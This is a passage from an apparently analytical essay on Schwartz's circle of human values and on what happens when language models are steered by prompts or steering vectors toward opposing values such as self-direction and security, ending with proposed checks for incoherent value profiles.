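| 2,261 residents, UK | 96% | −0.03 | 0.24 | 32% |
| 151 adults, US | 76% | −0.24 | 0.20 | 29% |
| 75 students, Iran | 89% | −0.33 | 0.16 | 27% |
| 54,673 residents of 29 European countries | 98% | −0.04 | 0.27 | 34% |

The first component is the weighted sum of the ten values that explains the most variation between people. It correlated at 0.98 or more with each person's plain average rating, so respondents differed most in how important they found values in general.

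In the European sample, no two values, even opposing ones, correlated below −0.04. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, at least 24 percent of people would be above average on both values in any opposing pair, against 25 percent for unrelated values. On raw ratings, then, people who care a lot about security are about as likely as anyone else to care about self-direction.

Centering subtracts each person's average rating to remove the general tendency. In the four-value example, both versions have the same correlations after centering, 0 for neighbors and −1 for opposites, so opposites that originally correlated at 0.2 look like perfect contradictions.

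Part of this drop is pure arithmetic. After centering, each person's k scores add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is zero too. If every value has the same variance v, and r̄ is the average correlation between two values, then

kv + k(k − 1)r̄v = 0

r̄ = −1/(k − 1)

With ten values, centering brings the average correlation to about −0.11, even if respondents answer at random. But random answers would give neighboring and opposing values the same correlation, so centering lowers the correlations without creating the values' order around the circle.

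The cosine rule that Abootorabi and colleagues use has the same property, since a value's similarities to the other nine also average −0.11. The rule therefore describes centered ratings on a perfect circle, and it would be badly wrong for raw ratings.

Centering the ratings makes the maps rounder but not more accurate. When Borg and Bardi forced the ten values onto a perfect circle, centered ratings fitted better than raw ones in all six samples. For the Iranian students, Stress (the measure of misfit) was 0.153 with centered ratings and 0.229 with raw ones. When they removed the circle constraint, raw ratings fitted slightly better in all six samples.

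Schwartz considers centering critical because people use rating scales differently and because he thinks trade-offs between values guide behavior. Borg and Bardi reply that the average rating, which centering removes, may itself be informative. Someone who rates everything low may not care much about values as guiding principles, while someone who rates many things high may be more "value-guided" in general.

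In the European sample, the average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. Centering lowered self-direction's correlation with a sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11, and security's from 0.07 to −0.08. Caring more about security than other people do is associated with, if anything, a slightly stronger sense of direction, but putting security ahead of one's other values is associated with a slightly weaker one.

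Response style could still explain some of this, because a person who agrees with every portrait may also agree with "I am always optimistic about my future". But the average rating also correlated at 0.14 with a question about health that people didn't answer by agreeing or disagreeing.

Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, simulated answers to test whether centering (also called ipsatization) recovers people's scores better than using the raw ratings. Centering usually did better when a common tendency affected all the ratings, but not when the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. A researcher who finds mostly positive correlations can't easily tell which situation applies, and Rudnev concludes that no general advice is possible.

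### Where one person fits on the circle

Correlations across people can't show how a single person's values fit together. A method called unfolding comes closer because it places people and values on the same map. It turns each rating into a target distance by subtracting it from the top of the scale. On a six-point scale, a person who rates self-direction 6 and security 2 has a target distance of 0 from self-direction and 4 from security. A computer then adjusts the positions of all the people and values until the distances on the map match these targets as closely as possible.

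The method doesn't assume that values form a circle, but if they do, the circle limits where a person can be placed on the map. Suppose the points for self-direction and security are 4 apart. A person's distances to the two points must then add up to at least 4, because a straight line is the shortest path between them. Someone who rated both values 6 should be at distance 0 from each, which is impossible. The best available position is halfway between them, as though both ratings had been 4.

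Borg, Bardi and Schwartz had earlier unfolded the five smaller samples using centered ratings. The values formed a circle in two dimensions each time, and most individuals fitted it well. With raw ratings, the circle needed a third dimension. In the smallest sample, the best two-dimensional map of raw ratings showed no circle. In three dimensions, the values lay on an almost flat disk, and people's distance from it depended mainly on their average rating, with those who rated everything high closer to the disk than those who rated everything low. The circle therefore describes how a person's values rank against each other, and the third dimension describes how much that person cares about values overall.

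A person can give opposing values equal weight and still fit the circle perfectly. Anyone equally far from self-direction and security is on the line that crosses the circle midway between them, from a point between achievement and hedonism to a point between benevolence and tradition. A person can thus value self-direction and security equally if other values matter more than both, or if all ten matter about the same, but ranking both at the top doesn't fit the circle.

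The same limit follows from the cosine curve that anchored models produced. On that curve, the scores of two opposing values always add up to zero, so if one is +1.2, the other must be −1.2.

Few people follow that curve exactly. Collins, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children*, used a test that the psychologists Gollan and Witte introduced in 2014. It compares a person's ranking of the ten values with ten ideal profiles, one for each value, and takes the highest rank correlation as the person's fit. A fit below 0.50 counts as poor. Adults in Gollan and Witte's study averaged 0.61, while random answers average 0.49 because taking the highest of ten correlations raises the score. The 329 Australian children in the 2017 study averaged 0.58, and the share above 0.50 rose unevenly from 53 percent of five-year-olds to 80 percent of twelve-year-olds.

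A good fit on this test doesn't rule out giving two opposing values top priority. An ambitious user might rank self-direction and security, which oppose each other, joint first, followed by achievement, power and hedonism (tied), stimulation, conformity, universalism and tradition (tied), and benevolence. This ranking correlates at 0.70 with the ideal profile for achievement, so the user would fit the circle better than the average adult.

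### How common such people are

Collins and colleagues report that Borg, Bardi and Schwartz concluded from their unfolding study that an adult is very unlikely to give high importance to opposing values. That conclusion is too strong if "high importance" means a high rating. In the European sample, the average respondent rated security third and self-direction fourth among the ten values, behind benevolence and universalism. Security and self-direction were both more than a third of a point above the average rating on a six-point scale. The typical European profile thus has two opposing values that are positive after centering, which could not happen if ratings followed the cosine curve.

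Fewer people are unusually high on both values. If two values follow a normal distribution and correlate at −0.2, the strong end of Steinmetz and colleagues' range, about 15 people in 1,000 would be at least one standard deviation above average on each. For unrelated values, the number would be 25, so the combination is rare mostly because it requires two strong values, whether or not they oppose each other. At −0.6, the number would fall to about 2. These figures are calculated, and a direct count of people who put two opposing values first would be better evidence.

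The German sociologist Helmut Klages scored values on separate dimensions instead of a circle. He used the name "active realists" for people who rate self-fulfillment highly as well as duty and security, and in German surveys they have often been the most common type. Klages used raw ratings, and centering them on each person's average would give many active realists a fairly flat profile. They hold opposing values in the sense that both matter a great deal to them, but they may not put both ahead of everything else.

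### Priorities in general and in the moment

A person's general priorities can also differ from what matters to them at a particular moment. Skimina (2020), in *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*, calls the general priorities "value traits" and the momentary ones "value states". She had 374 people complete a values questionnaire and then prompted them on their phones seven times a day for a week. Each time, they reported what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and how important various values had been in that activity.

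A correlation can exist within people even when there is none between people, so nobody can safely infer one from the other. For example, people who cared more than others about those close to them didn't take part in religious practices more often. Yet caring for others became more important to people during religious practices, perhaps because they were praying for their families.

*Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021) combines two distinctions, between-person versus within-person and traits versus states, into four structures of values.

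| | Value traits | Value states |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | Do people who value self-direction more than others do value security less? | Do people whose activities served self-direction more than other people's served security less? |
| Within a person | Does someone who ranks self-direction high rank security low? | When self-direction matters more than usual to someone, does security matter less than usual? |

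The researchers surveyed three overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults, with an average age of 24, in three rounds five to seven weeks apart. Each round included a questionnaire and a week of phone prompts. All four structures were stable over time, and each matched the circle to some degree. Skimina and colleagues argue that the within-person structure of states captures the theory most accurately, because Schwartz's argument is about what happens when one person acts on a value.

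A value profile saved in a settings page records one person's ranking, so it resembles the within-person structure of traits. A request to express two values in one answer is closer to the within-person structure of states. Most of the survey evidence consists of between-person correlations of traits, which resemble neither case, and the correction formula relies on those correlations.

Skimina's findings partly support the case for the human pattern. Value states reproduced the circle during activities that people had chosen freely, so people do tend not to pursue opposing values in the same act. A model may likewise find it hard to serve both in a single answer. But each phone prompt covered only a quarter of an hour of everyday activity, so the prompts are weak evidence about advice that covers months, such as a plan to take a year's leave that serves one value now and protects the other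 for later.

### Whether holding both is uncomfortable

If opposing values exclude each other, people who hold both should be under some pressure to change. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues looked for this pressure in 7,126 children and adolescents from seven cultural groups (*Value incoherence precedes value change*, 2024). They call a profile incoherent if values on opposite sides of the circle are similarly important while neighboring values differ in importance. They used unfolding to measure how badly each participant's initial profile fitted the map, then correlated that misfit with how much the participant's values changed later.

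Children with less coherent profiles changed more. Of 88 correlations between incoherence and change, across 13 samples and several ways of measuring change, 80 were positive and significant. A child's difference from the pattern in their own sample apparently predicted change better (pooled correlations of 0.29 to 0.40) than their difference from Schwartz's theoretical circle (0.15 to 0.20).

This fits Bardi and colleagues' idea that discomfort pushes people toward a coherent set of values, but careless answering could also explain part of the result. A child who ticks boxes at random will fit the map badly and give different answers next time. The correlations also don't show that the later values were more coherent. Adults' values change much less than children's, so an adult with an unusual profile may well keep it.

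Research on felt conflict gives the circle less support. In *The content of internal conflicts* (2012), 250 students described an important conflict they were going through and named the values at odds in it. These values were usually not opposites on the circle. Chance alone favors that result, because only 5 of the 45 possible pairs of ten values are exact opposites. The same result would be expected if most people have already settled which side of the circle they prefer. Someone who cares little about security won't agonize over giving it up, but someone who cares about both benevolence and security may be torn over lending money to a friend.

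A conflict can arise within one side of the circle. In *Personal values and conflicting motivational forces in the context of imposed change*, Sverdlik and Oreg studied 107 employees whose campus was moving. They argue that imposed change puts different aspects of the same value dimension in conflict. For example, an employee who values openness might like the novelty of a new campus but resent having had no say. The conflict hid much of the connection between the employees' values and their reactions to the move.

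Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Value Conflicts on Stress in Chinese College Students*, tested whether holding opposing values goes with stress. They surveyed 752 students and scored the conflict between two opposing groups of values, a and b, as

conflict = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|

The conflict score is highest when both values are important and equally so. For example, centered ratings of +1 and +1 give a score of 1, while +1 and −1 give −2.

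Students who felt a conflict between self-enhancement and self-transcendence were somewhat more stressed, partly because they had a less clear idea of who they were. Among students who saw themselves as less independent of other people, this conflict was not linked to an unclear self-image. Conflict between openness to change (which includes self-direction) and conservation (which includes security) had no significant link to stress.

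These results are harder to trust because the paper doesn't mention reversing its scale, on which 1 means "very similar" to the portrait and 6 means "not at all". If the researchers left the scale that way, a high conflict score would mean that a student cared little about either value.

Daniel and colleagues also cite a study of Flemish workers as evidence that people who hold very different values feel conflicted. Bouckenooghe, Buelens and colleagues found more stress among workers who reported more value conflict in a working paper on the subject, *The Prediction of Stress by Values and Value Conflict* (2004). But they measured conflict between a worker's own values and those of the job, with items such as "I must compromise my values at work." A user whose employer leaves no room for independence might score high on that scale without feeling any conflict among their own values. That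 user may want help changing jobs and doesn't need a more consistent set of values.

### What "both at +2" asks for

The user with the business plan could mean two things by setting self-direction and security to +2. One is absolute importance, where each number describes how much a value matters regardless of the others. This is the most natural reading of the format Kim and colleagues use, since +2 stands for "strongly values". Raw ratings show that caring a great deal about both values is fairly ordinary. On this reading, the user is asking the model not to neglect either one.

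Under relative priority, +2 means two points above the user's own average, as in the centered profiles that Poole and Jahanbakhsh use, so the scores must add up to zero. If two of the ten values are at +2, the other eight must average −0.5, which is unusual but possible. The user is saying that self-direction and security should both outrank considerations such as achievement and conformity. Setting all ten values to +2 would be impossible on this reading, although it would make sense if the scores expressed absolute importance. On either reading, the order between self-direction and security remains open.

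The choice between these readings matters most if a developer corrects profiles automatically. In the version of the four-value example where opposites correlate at 0.2 in the raw ratings, the correction formula turns a request for +2 and +2 into +1.71 and +1.71, with the same settings as before (σ² = 0.2). It makes a larger change to a request for +2 and −2, which becomes +1.60 and −1.60, because people in these data who rate one value high tend to rate its opposite high too. After centering, the same survey answers give a correlation of −1, and the formula reduces the request for +2 and +2 to zero.

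A developer who applies centered correlations to ratings that the user meant as absolute would erase a combination that is common in the raw data, which is rating both opposing values highly. The wording of the settings page can prevent this. Users would answer "How much does security matter to you?" with an absolute rating and "What should give way when you can't have everything?" with a priority. A user could truthfully answer "a great deal" to the first question for both values and still have no answer to the second.

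## What models do when steered toward opposing values

A person can care a great deal about both self-direction and security, but a model given both as targets has to express them in a single answer. If models learn the human trade-off from their training text, a request for +2 on both should tend to fail, and developers who promise to carry out any combination will often be unable to do so. If models don't learn it, the value circle is a poor guide to which requests will fail.

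Researchers have looked for the trade-off in models' answers and in the vectors used to steer the models. Most experiments steer a model toward one value and measure the effect on the others. Far fewer test a request for two opposing values together, like the one from the user with the business plan.

### One value at a time

A model can combine two values only if it can express each one alone, which current models can do. Zhang and colleagues wrote three scenarios for each of 12 pairs of conflicting values and had ten models respond from different positions. In one scenario, a government wants total data surveillance to prevent terrorism, and the models either gave their own decision or argued as a security official or a civil-rights activist.

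GPT-4o then rated how strongly each response reflected a value, from 1 to 6, and the researchers subtracted each model's average rating. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest with a supporting role, lowest with an opposing role, and in between with no role. On average, a value scored 1.68 points above the model's average with a supporting role and 0.78 points below it with an opposing role. Security changed least between the two roles, by 1.58 points, and was the only value that stayed above average when the role opposed it.

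GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max received a blunter prompt stating that a single supreme principle governed their whole worldview. Each of the ten values ranked first in the responses when the prompt named it, even power and hedonism, which otherwise ranked ninth or tenth. So if a model fails to honor two opposing values together, it is unlikely to be because it can't express one of them.

Steering toward one value can still lower its opposite. For *Value Portrait*, GPT-4o rated how similar replies to real questions were to its own thoughts. About 46 people had already rated each reply in the same way and filled in a values questionnaire. A reply counted toward a value if people's ratings of it correlated at 0.3 or more with their questionnaire scores for that value. The researchers then told GPT-4o that it held a particular value, such as power, and measured how its scores changed.

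| Opposing values | Change in the second when the prompt names the first | Change in the first when the prompt names the second |
|---|---|---|
| Power, universalism | −1.10 | −0.41 |
| Achievement, benevolence | −0.07 | −0.26 |
| Hedonism, tradition | −0.29 | −0.39 |
| Stimulation, conformity | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Self-direction, security | +0.39 | +0.84 |

Four of the five pairs behaved as the value circle predicts, and the rest of the results loosely followed it. Averaged over the ten prompts, the named value rose by 0.47 and its two neighbors by 0.22. Values two or three steps away barely changed, and values four or five steps away fell by 0.22.

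The exception is security and self-direction, the pair in the business question. Telling GPT-4o that it valued security raised its self-direction score by 0.84, more than the 0.48 it gained from a prompt for self-direction. Security rose under almost any prompt, including all 25 demographic descriptions the researchers tried, one of which stated only a gender. It rose by 0.40 on average under the eight value prompts that named neither security nor self-direction, so its 0.39 gain in the table is unremarkable. Self-direction rose by only 0.23 under those eight prompts, so its gain of 0.84 needs another explanation.

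The resemblance to the circle may also come partly from the test. One reply can count toward two neighboring values if the same people hold both, so the two scores will tend to rise together regardless of what the model has learned. The steering results cover only one model, from 2024. They show that prompting for one value often lowers its opposite, but not consistently enough to assume it will for a particular pair.

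### Two values in one request

Kim and colleagues put two values in the same prompt. They chose similar, opposed and mixed pairs and requested them at intensities of (+2, +2), (+2, +1), (+1, +2) and (−2, −2). For each value, they measured the steering gain:

Δ = intensity with steering − intensity without steering

If two values are independent, each gain should depend only on the intensity requested for that value. If each step of requested intensity adds 1.5 points (an invented number), a request for (+2, +1) should produce gains of 3 and 1.5, and a request for (+1, +2) should produce gains of 1.5 and 3. Results for similar values came close to this pattern. Plotted as arrows, they leaned toward the value with the higher target, at angles that roughly matched the ratio of the targets.

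When two values were opposed, models tended to put one ahead of the other rather than combine them in this way. The opposed pairs, taken from Schwartz's theory, were conformity with hedonism and power with universalism. The clearest case was (−2, −2), where both values should have fallen, but one often dropped sharply while the other fell much less or even rose slightly. A trade-off would produce this result, since pushing a model away from conformity also pushes it toward hedonism.

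But the result has other possible causes. When hedonism was the only value in the prompt, positive targets raised it well but negative targets did little to lower it, so it might not have fallen even without conformity. Refusals were also most common at −2. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, declined to play someone who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them. A refusal leaves a value near its usual level, which looks the same in the averages as one value blocking another.

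Positive targets have a different problem. Kim and colleagues found that models already expressed security strongly without steering, which left little room for it to rise. If a request for self-direction and security at +2 each raised only self-direction, the model might seem to have favored self-direction. But its answer could still express both values strongly, as the user asked. Kim and colleagues define steerability by the level a value reaches, while the steering gain measures only how far it moved.

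A fairer measure of conflict would compare the gain in security when it is the only target with its gain when self-direction is also a target:

interference = Δ(security alone) − Δ(security with self-direction)

A result of zero would mean that the user loses no security when self-direction is added. Repeating the calculation with security and a value at right angles to it on the circle would show how much of the loss comes from just having a second instruction in the prompt. Kim and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and they don't plot self-direction with security. Their results are good evidence that opposed values combine less predictably than similar ones, but weaker evidence about why, or about how much the user in the business question would lose.

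Researchers also steered models on five values at once, assigning the intensities +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2 in five different orders. The value with the +2 target largely determined the result. Values with negative targets mostly moved toward neutral without becoming negative. With universalism at +2 and benevolence at −2, the positive target usually prevailed, even though the user had asked for these neighboring values to differ. When universalism was at +2, conformity sometimes fell despite having a positive target.

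One published prompt describes a person who strongly values pleasure, strongly rejects excitement, weakly rejects independence, and weakly values both achievement and power. It asks whether this person would give a large sum to charity or keep a luxury they have been saving for. In all six published replies, the person keeps the luxury. The question is easy for this profile because none of the five values favors giving, but it shows how one strong target can decide the answer while the others only add supporting reasons. Mistral's reply, for instance, cites the person's dislike of excitement as a reason not to make a sacrifice.

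In each of these tests, only one value had a target of +2. The tests don't show what a model does when two opposing values share the highest target and it can't settle the conflict by following the strongest instruction.

Kim and colleagues also found that steering toward a value changed answers about as much when the question had little to do with the value as when it was closely related. Models often offered a rationale based on the value even when the question gave them little reason to. With self-direction and security both in the prompt, even the question about laptop insurance might get an answer that weighs independence against safety. A developer would avoid this by selecting values by relevance, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh do, instead of putting a whole profile in the prompt.

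### Which value prevails

If one value tends to dominate the model's answers, the user needs to know which. The value circle doesn't show this, because it treats opposites symmetrically. The model's own leaning and the wording of the question probably matter more.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of wording by adding pressure to the prompt. They warned that any delay would lead to systemic failure, ruled out compromise and demanded an immediate choice. All ten models gave security a higher priority than they had in ordinary conflicts, by 0.58 points on average. The priority of stimulation fell in nine models and that of hedonism in all ten. Three versions of the prompt with different degrees of urgency gave similar results on Qwen3-Max.

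The researchers also asked the models to criticize each value and rated the responses from −2 (critique) to +2 (endorsement). Self-direction averaged +0.57 and scored at or above zero in all ten models, while security averaged +0.03 and did so in only five. The models were more willing to defend self-direction as a principle, but gave security more weight when they had to choose quickly.

For the business question, this suggests that a user who says their employer wants an answer by tonight may get more cautious advice than one who mentions no deadline. Some of that caution would be sensible, since a rushed decision is riskier. But the older models in Liscio and colleagues' conversations leaned toward self-direction when nobody steered them, so a developer can't assume which way a model will lean. The developer would have to test the model in use with the kinds of wording its users write.

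### Whether steering vectors form a circle

Abootorabi and colleagues looked inside models for the human arrangement of values, because outputs can't show whether a model represents values that way or merely knows what someone who values power would probably say. They assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a particular value and one that is neutral. The questions covered 20 values: the 19 in the refined theory plus objectivity, which they treat as a form of universalism. For each value, they built steering vectors with seven methods and recorded how each shifted the model's hidden states.

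Four of the seven methods derive a direction from the differences between the model's activations for the two kinds of answer, which is the standard way to build a steering vector. The other three search for any vector that makes the model choose the value-expressing answer, even if it has little to do with how the model represents the value.

Before comparing the vectors, the researchers centered them by subtracting the average of all twenty:

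ṽᵢ = vᵢ − mean(v)

As with survey ratings, centering forces a slightly negative average. If the twenty centered vectors are equally long, the average cosine between pairs is −1/19, or about −0.05, whatever the model has learned. Centering also removes anything the vectors share, such as a general tendency to make value-laden claims.

Abootorabi and colleagues ranked all 190 pairs of the twenty vectors twice, once by the cosine between the vectors and once by closeness on the value circle, and correlated the two rankings. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

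| Method | What it relies on | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activation differences | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA | Activation differences | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | Activation differences | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | Activation differences | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| BiPO | Effect on the model's choice | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | Effect on the model's choice | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | Effect on the model's choice | 0.03 | −0.06 |
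| No steering | Activations alone | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Models evidently contain some of the human arrangement of values, and methods based on activation differences reveal it. With CAA, the simplest of these methods, the correlation rose steadily with size among Qwen3.5 models, from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion. The much larger Gemma 4 31B reached only 0.38, so size isn't the only factor.

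A vector can steer a model well even if it doesn't fit the circle. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, methods from both families made the model choose the value-expressing answer more often, by 5.5 to 11.7 percentage points. The results were less even on Llama 3.1 8B, where three of the methods based on activation differences raised that rate by 17.6 to 19.9 points and no method based on the model's choices raised it by more than 7.5.

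A correlation of 0.51 is moderate and explains about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. The paper overstates its statistical significance by treating the 190 pairs as independent, even though each vector appears in 19 of them. The results on new data are more convincing. The correlation for SAS was 0.45 with fresh examples and 0.44 with reworded ones. For CAA on Llama 3.1 8B, however, the paper gives 0.37 in one comparison and 0.50 in another, so small differences between models shouldn't be given much weight.

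Most of the examples came from arguments that people had labeled with the values each one expresses, and one argument can express several. If security and conformity often appear in the same arguments, their vectors will resemble each other for that reason alone. When the researchers gave preference to arguments with a single label, the correlation for SAS fell to 0.31. About half the examples in that test still had more than one label, so mixed arguments could account for more of the pattern than the drop to 0.31 reflects. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell in that test, from 0.22 to 0.12.

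Instruction tuning weakened the human arrangement of values for every method that had shown it. Since nearly everyone uses instruction-tuned models, the arrangement is weakest in the models people give value profiles to.

### Adding opposing vectors

The angle between two vectors determines how much they interfere when a developer adds them. Let d₁ and d₂ be steering vectors of length 1 for self-direction and security, with cosine c between them. The push that their sum gives along d₁ is

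d₁ · (d₁ + d₂) = 1 + c

and the push along d₂ is the same. If the vectors are at right angles, c is 0 and each value keeps its full push. At c = −0.4 each keeps 0.6 of it, and at c = −1 each keeps nothing. For neighbors with a cosine of 0.81, the push grows to 1.81, so two similar values strengthen each other.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh raise cancellation only as a possibility. Their results for steering with two values average over compatible and opposing targets, so they don't show how much cancellation occurs. Abootorabi and colleagues' measurements suggest that it is usually partial. For SAS, the average cosine between closely related values was about 0.40 higher than the average between values from opposing higher-order groups. If the average for related values is at least zero, the average for opposing groups is at least about −0.40, which would leave each value with at least about 0.6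 of its push. Individual pairs could cancel more than this average.

A developer can make up for the loss by multiplying both vectors by 1/(1 + c), which restores a push of 1 for each value. At c = −0.4 the factor is 1.67. At c = −0.9 it is 10, and the combined edit is about 4.5 times as long as a single vector. Strong edits damage the model's output. In Abootorabi and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose with the strength of steering up to a point and then fell. At c = −1 the vectors cancel completely, so no factor works. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest giving each value its own weight or adjusting the strength to the situation. This could help with moderate conflicts but can't restore both pushes when the vectors cancel completely.

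This calculation needs the right cosine, and centering makes a large difference to it. Abootorabi and colleagues center vectors to compare them, but CAA adds the uncentered vector during generation. Suppose each vector consists of a shared part m and a part specific to its value, a₁ or a₂. Let m be twice as long as the specific parts and at right angles to them, and let a₁ and a₂ be exact opposites. The cosine between the two complete vectors is then (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. By the formula, each value should get 1.6 times its usual push. Yet the sum is

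(m + a₁) + (m + a₂) = 2m

If the parts specific to self-direction and security cancel when the two steering vectors are added, the model gets only a double push toward whatever the vectors have in common. Mittal and colleagues' first vectors, which had cosines above 0.9, came close to this. A developer who checks only the uncentered cosine would conclude that the two values support each other.

Opposing values are harder to add when their vectors closely fit the human pattern, so vectors chosen only for their effect on the model's choices may have an advantage. On Qwen3.5-9B, methods that choose vectors this way gave related and opposing values nearly the same average cosine. Since the overall average after centering is close to −0.05, two opposing vectors would typically keep about 95 percent of their push when added together.

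This describes the edit to the hidden state, and later layers can change how it affects the answer. Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward one value at a time, so they didn't test these sums. Steering vectors may also be too weak for the problem to matter much in practice. When Kim and colleagues applied a similar method to Qwen3-32B, it shifted some values but gave only limited control even over single ones. So the prompt tests are still the better guide to what a user would see.

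### Spillover from one value to others

The fit to the circle matters more for values the user didn't mention. Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward each of the 20 values and measured how often the model chose answers expressing each of the other 19. Some vectors raise nearly every score, and some values score higher whichever vector is used, as security did in the GPT-4o results. The researchers removed both effects by subtracting each vector's average and each tested value's average. They then checked whether the remaining changes declined with distance around the circle.

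One of their measures equals 1 if the decline is perfectly steady and 0 if distance makes no difference. On Qwen3.5-9B, the methods based on activation differences scored 0.33 to 0.83, and the methods based on the model's choices scored 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama 3.1 8B, the activation-based methods scored 0.43 to 0.99, and the choice-based methods scored below zero, which means their side effects tended to increase with distance around the circle.

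Because averages were subtracted from these results, a negative number for an opposing value means that the value gained less than one would expect from the two averages, though its score may still have gone up. The alternative to each value-expressing answer was neutral, so the test can't detect a model actively arguing against a value.

It is also unclear whether the geometry causes the spillover. The comparison covers seven methods and two models, and the methods differ in many ways besides their geometry. Fit to the circle predicted human-like spillover better than the gain in accuracy did, but on one of the two main measures the advantage in correlation was only 0.06.

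With a method that follows the circle, a developer can more easily foresee that steering toward security will favor conformity, but the method will lose more of the requested values when the user also asks for self-direction. A method that ignores the circle may preserve both requested values and change unrelated ones in ways that nobody expected.

### Patterns of the models' own

Kang and colleagues' results seem to contradict all this, since a model's own graph of values predicted side effects better than a graph based on Schwartz's theory. Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Their Gemma had 2 billion parameters, and in Abootorabi and colleagues' tests a newer Gemma with 1 billion correlated with the circle at only 0.13, too weak to distinguish from chance. Size is a weaker explanation for Kang and colleagues' other model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, because Abootorabi and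 colleagues found a clear circle in a Llama of that size.

The two teams also measured different things. Distance on a circle is symmetrical, so if security is close to benevolence, benevolence is equally close to security. A causal graph can include one-way effects, and describing steering seems to require them. In the *Value Portrait* results, telling GPT-4o that it valued benevolence raised security by 1.08, its largest change under any of the ten prompts, but telling it that it valued security didn't change benevolence at all. A circle can't represent both results, even if it describes the average well.

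Zhang and colleagues' pressure test produced another pattern that the circle doesn't predict. Hedonism and tradition are opposites on the ten-value circle, but both fell in priority. Tradition's neighbors, conformity and security, rose. The models treated urgent decisions as a matter of safety and results, which makes sense in an emergency but doesn't match Schwartz's groups. Human priorities might shift in the same way under such pressure. Either way, a developer can't use the circle to predict how a model's values will move when the situation changes.

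Models' values also differ from people's before any steering. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, after converting both to scores on Schwartz's ten values. Most models were farther from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Differences in average values accounted for about 92 percent of the squared distance, and differences in the spread of answers accounted for the rest. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country did.

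A model whose default values fall outside the human range can still make human-like trade-offs, such as expressing less universalism when steered toward power. But its unusual defaults complicate the correction formula, which measures a request in standard deviations from the human average. A user who asks for security at +2 on that scale may be asking for little more than the model expresses by default, or for less. The formula would then correct a request that hardly changes the model's answer.

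Developers who want to know what will be lost by combining values therefore have to measure it on their own model. In the *Value Portrait* test, the security prompt raised both security and self-direction in GPT-4o, whereas a developer who consulted only the value circle would have warned the user with the business plan that more security meant less self-direction. That test used ratings of other people's dilemmas, though, and a reply about this user's job might still have required giving up one value for the other.

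## How a model could detect an incoherent value request

A model can warn the user with the business plan only if something flags the request. A developer could check the stated profile against the value circle, compare it with other people's profiles, check whether the question involves both values, or read the model's activations. These methods detect different things, because a request can contradict itself, be unusual, or just be hard to satisfy on a particular question.

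### Checking the profile against the circle

The simplest check needs only the numbers that the user has set. The score below is an illustration, not a published method. Let pᵢ be the intensity requested for value i, and θᵢⱼ the angle between values i and j on the circle:

C = −Σ pᵢpⱼ cos θᵢⱼ / Σ |pᵢpⱼ|

Both sums run over all pairs of values. C is 1 if every pair goes fully against the circle and −1 if every pair fits it perfectly. With ten values spaced 36 degrees apart, it gives these results:

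| Request | C |
|---|---|
| Self-direction +2, security +2 | 1 |
| Self-direction +2, stimulation +2 | −0.81 |
| Self-direction +2, security −2 | −1 |
| All ten values at +2 | 0.11 |

In the first row, the only pair has a product of 4 and a cosine of −1, so C = −(4 × −1)/4 = 1. In the last row, the 45 cosines add up to −5, so C = 5/45.

As that last result shows, C can be low even when a request contains direct conflicts. A request for all ten values contains five pairs of exact opposites, but the compatible pairs nearly cancel them out. If the user adds any third value at +2 to self-direction and security, C drops from 1 to 0.33 because the new value is as compatible with one of them as it is opposed to the other, even though the conflict over the job hasn't changed. A developer could score only the worst pair, but then a request for all ten values would score as badly as a request for two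 opposites.

The score also doesn't depend on how strongly the user feels. Intensities of +0.1 and +0.1 for self-direction and security give a C of 1, and so do −2 and −2, although someone who cares little about either value has little conflict to resolve. A saved profile with security at +2 and a new message with security at −2 would also score 1 if the program treated them as two entries at the same angle. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a contradiction from a demanding request, so a program should first check for duplicate entries, which it can do without any psychological theory.

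Some conflicts get low scores. Benevolence and security at +2 each score only 0.31, yet they conflict when a struggling friend asks for a loan. Self-direction in action and personal security score 0.68 instead of 1 when the refined theory's nineteen values are evenly spaced, and 0.59 on the twenty-value circle that Abootorabi and colleagues use. Schwartz and Cieciuch note that the theory specifies only the order of the values, so all these scores depend on an assumed spacing. If the user's numbers express absolute importance instead of relative priority, a C of 1 can describe a fairly ordinary person.

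The published score most similar to this one is K, a measure of misfit that Daniel and colleagues calculated for each child from an unfolding map. One version of K compares the child with Schwartz's theoretical circle, so a developer could calculate that version for a single new user.

K needs ratings of all the values, though, so it can't assess a request that names only two. K also rises when neighboring values differ. Daniel and colleagues give the example of someone who values achievement highly and power very little. The illustrative score behaves the same way, with a C of 0.81 for achievement at +2 and power at −2. But it isn't incoherent to want to do well at work without being in charge of anyone.

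### Comparing the profile with other people's

A second detector measures how far a profile lies from the profiles of real people, such as the 53,472 in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data. The distance should allow for correlations between values, as the penalty for rare profiles in the correction formula does. For two values with correlation r, measured in standard deviations from the population average, it is

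d² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2r z₁z₂) / (1 − r²)

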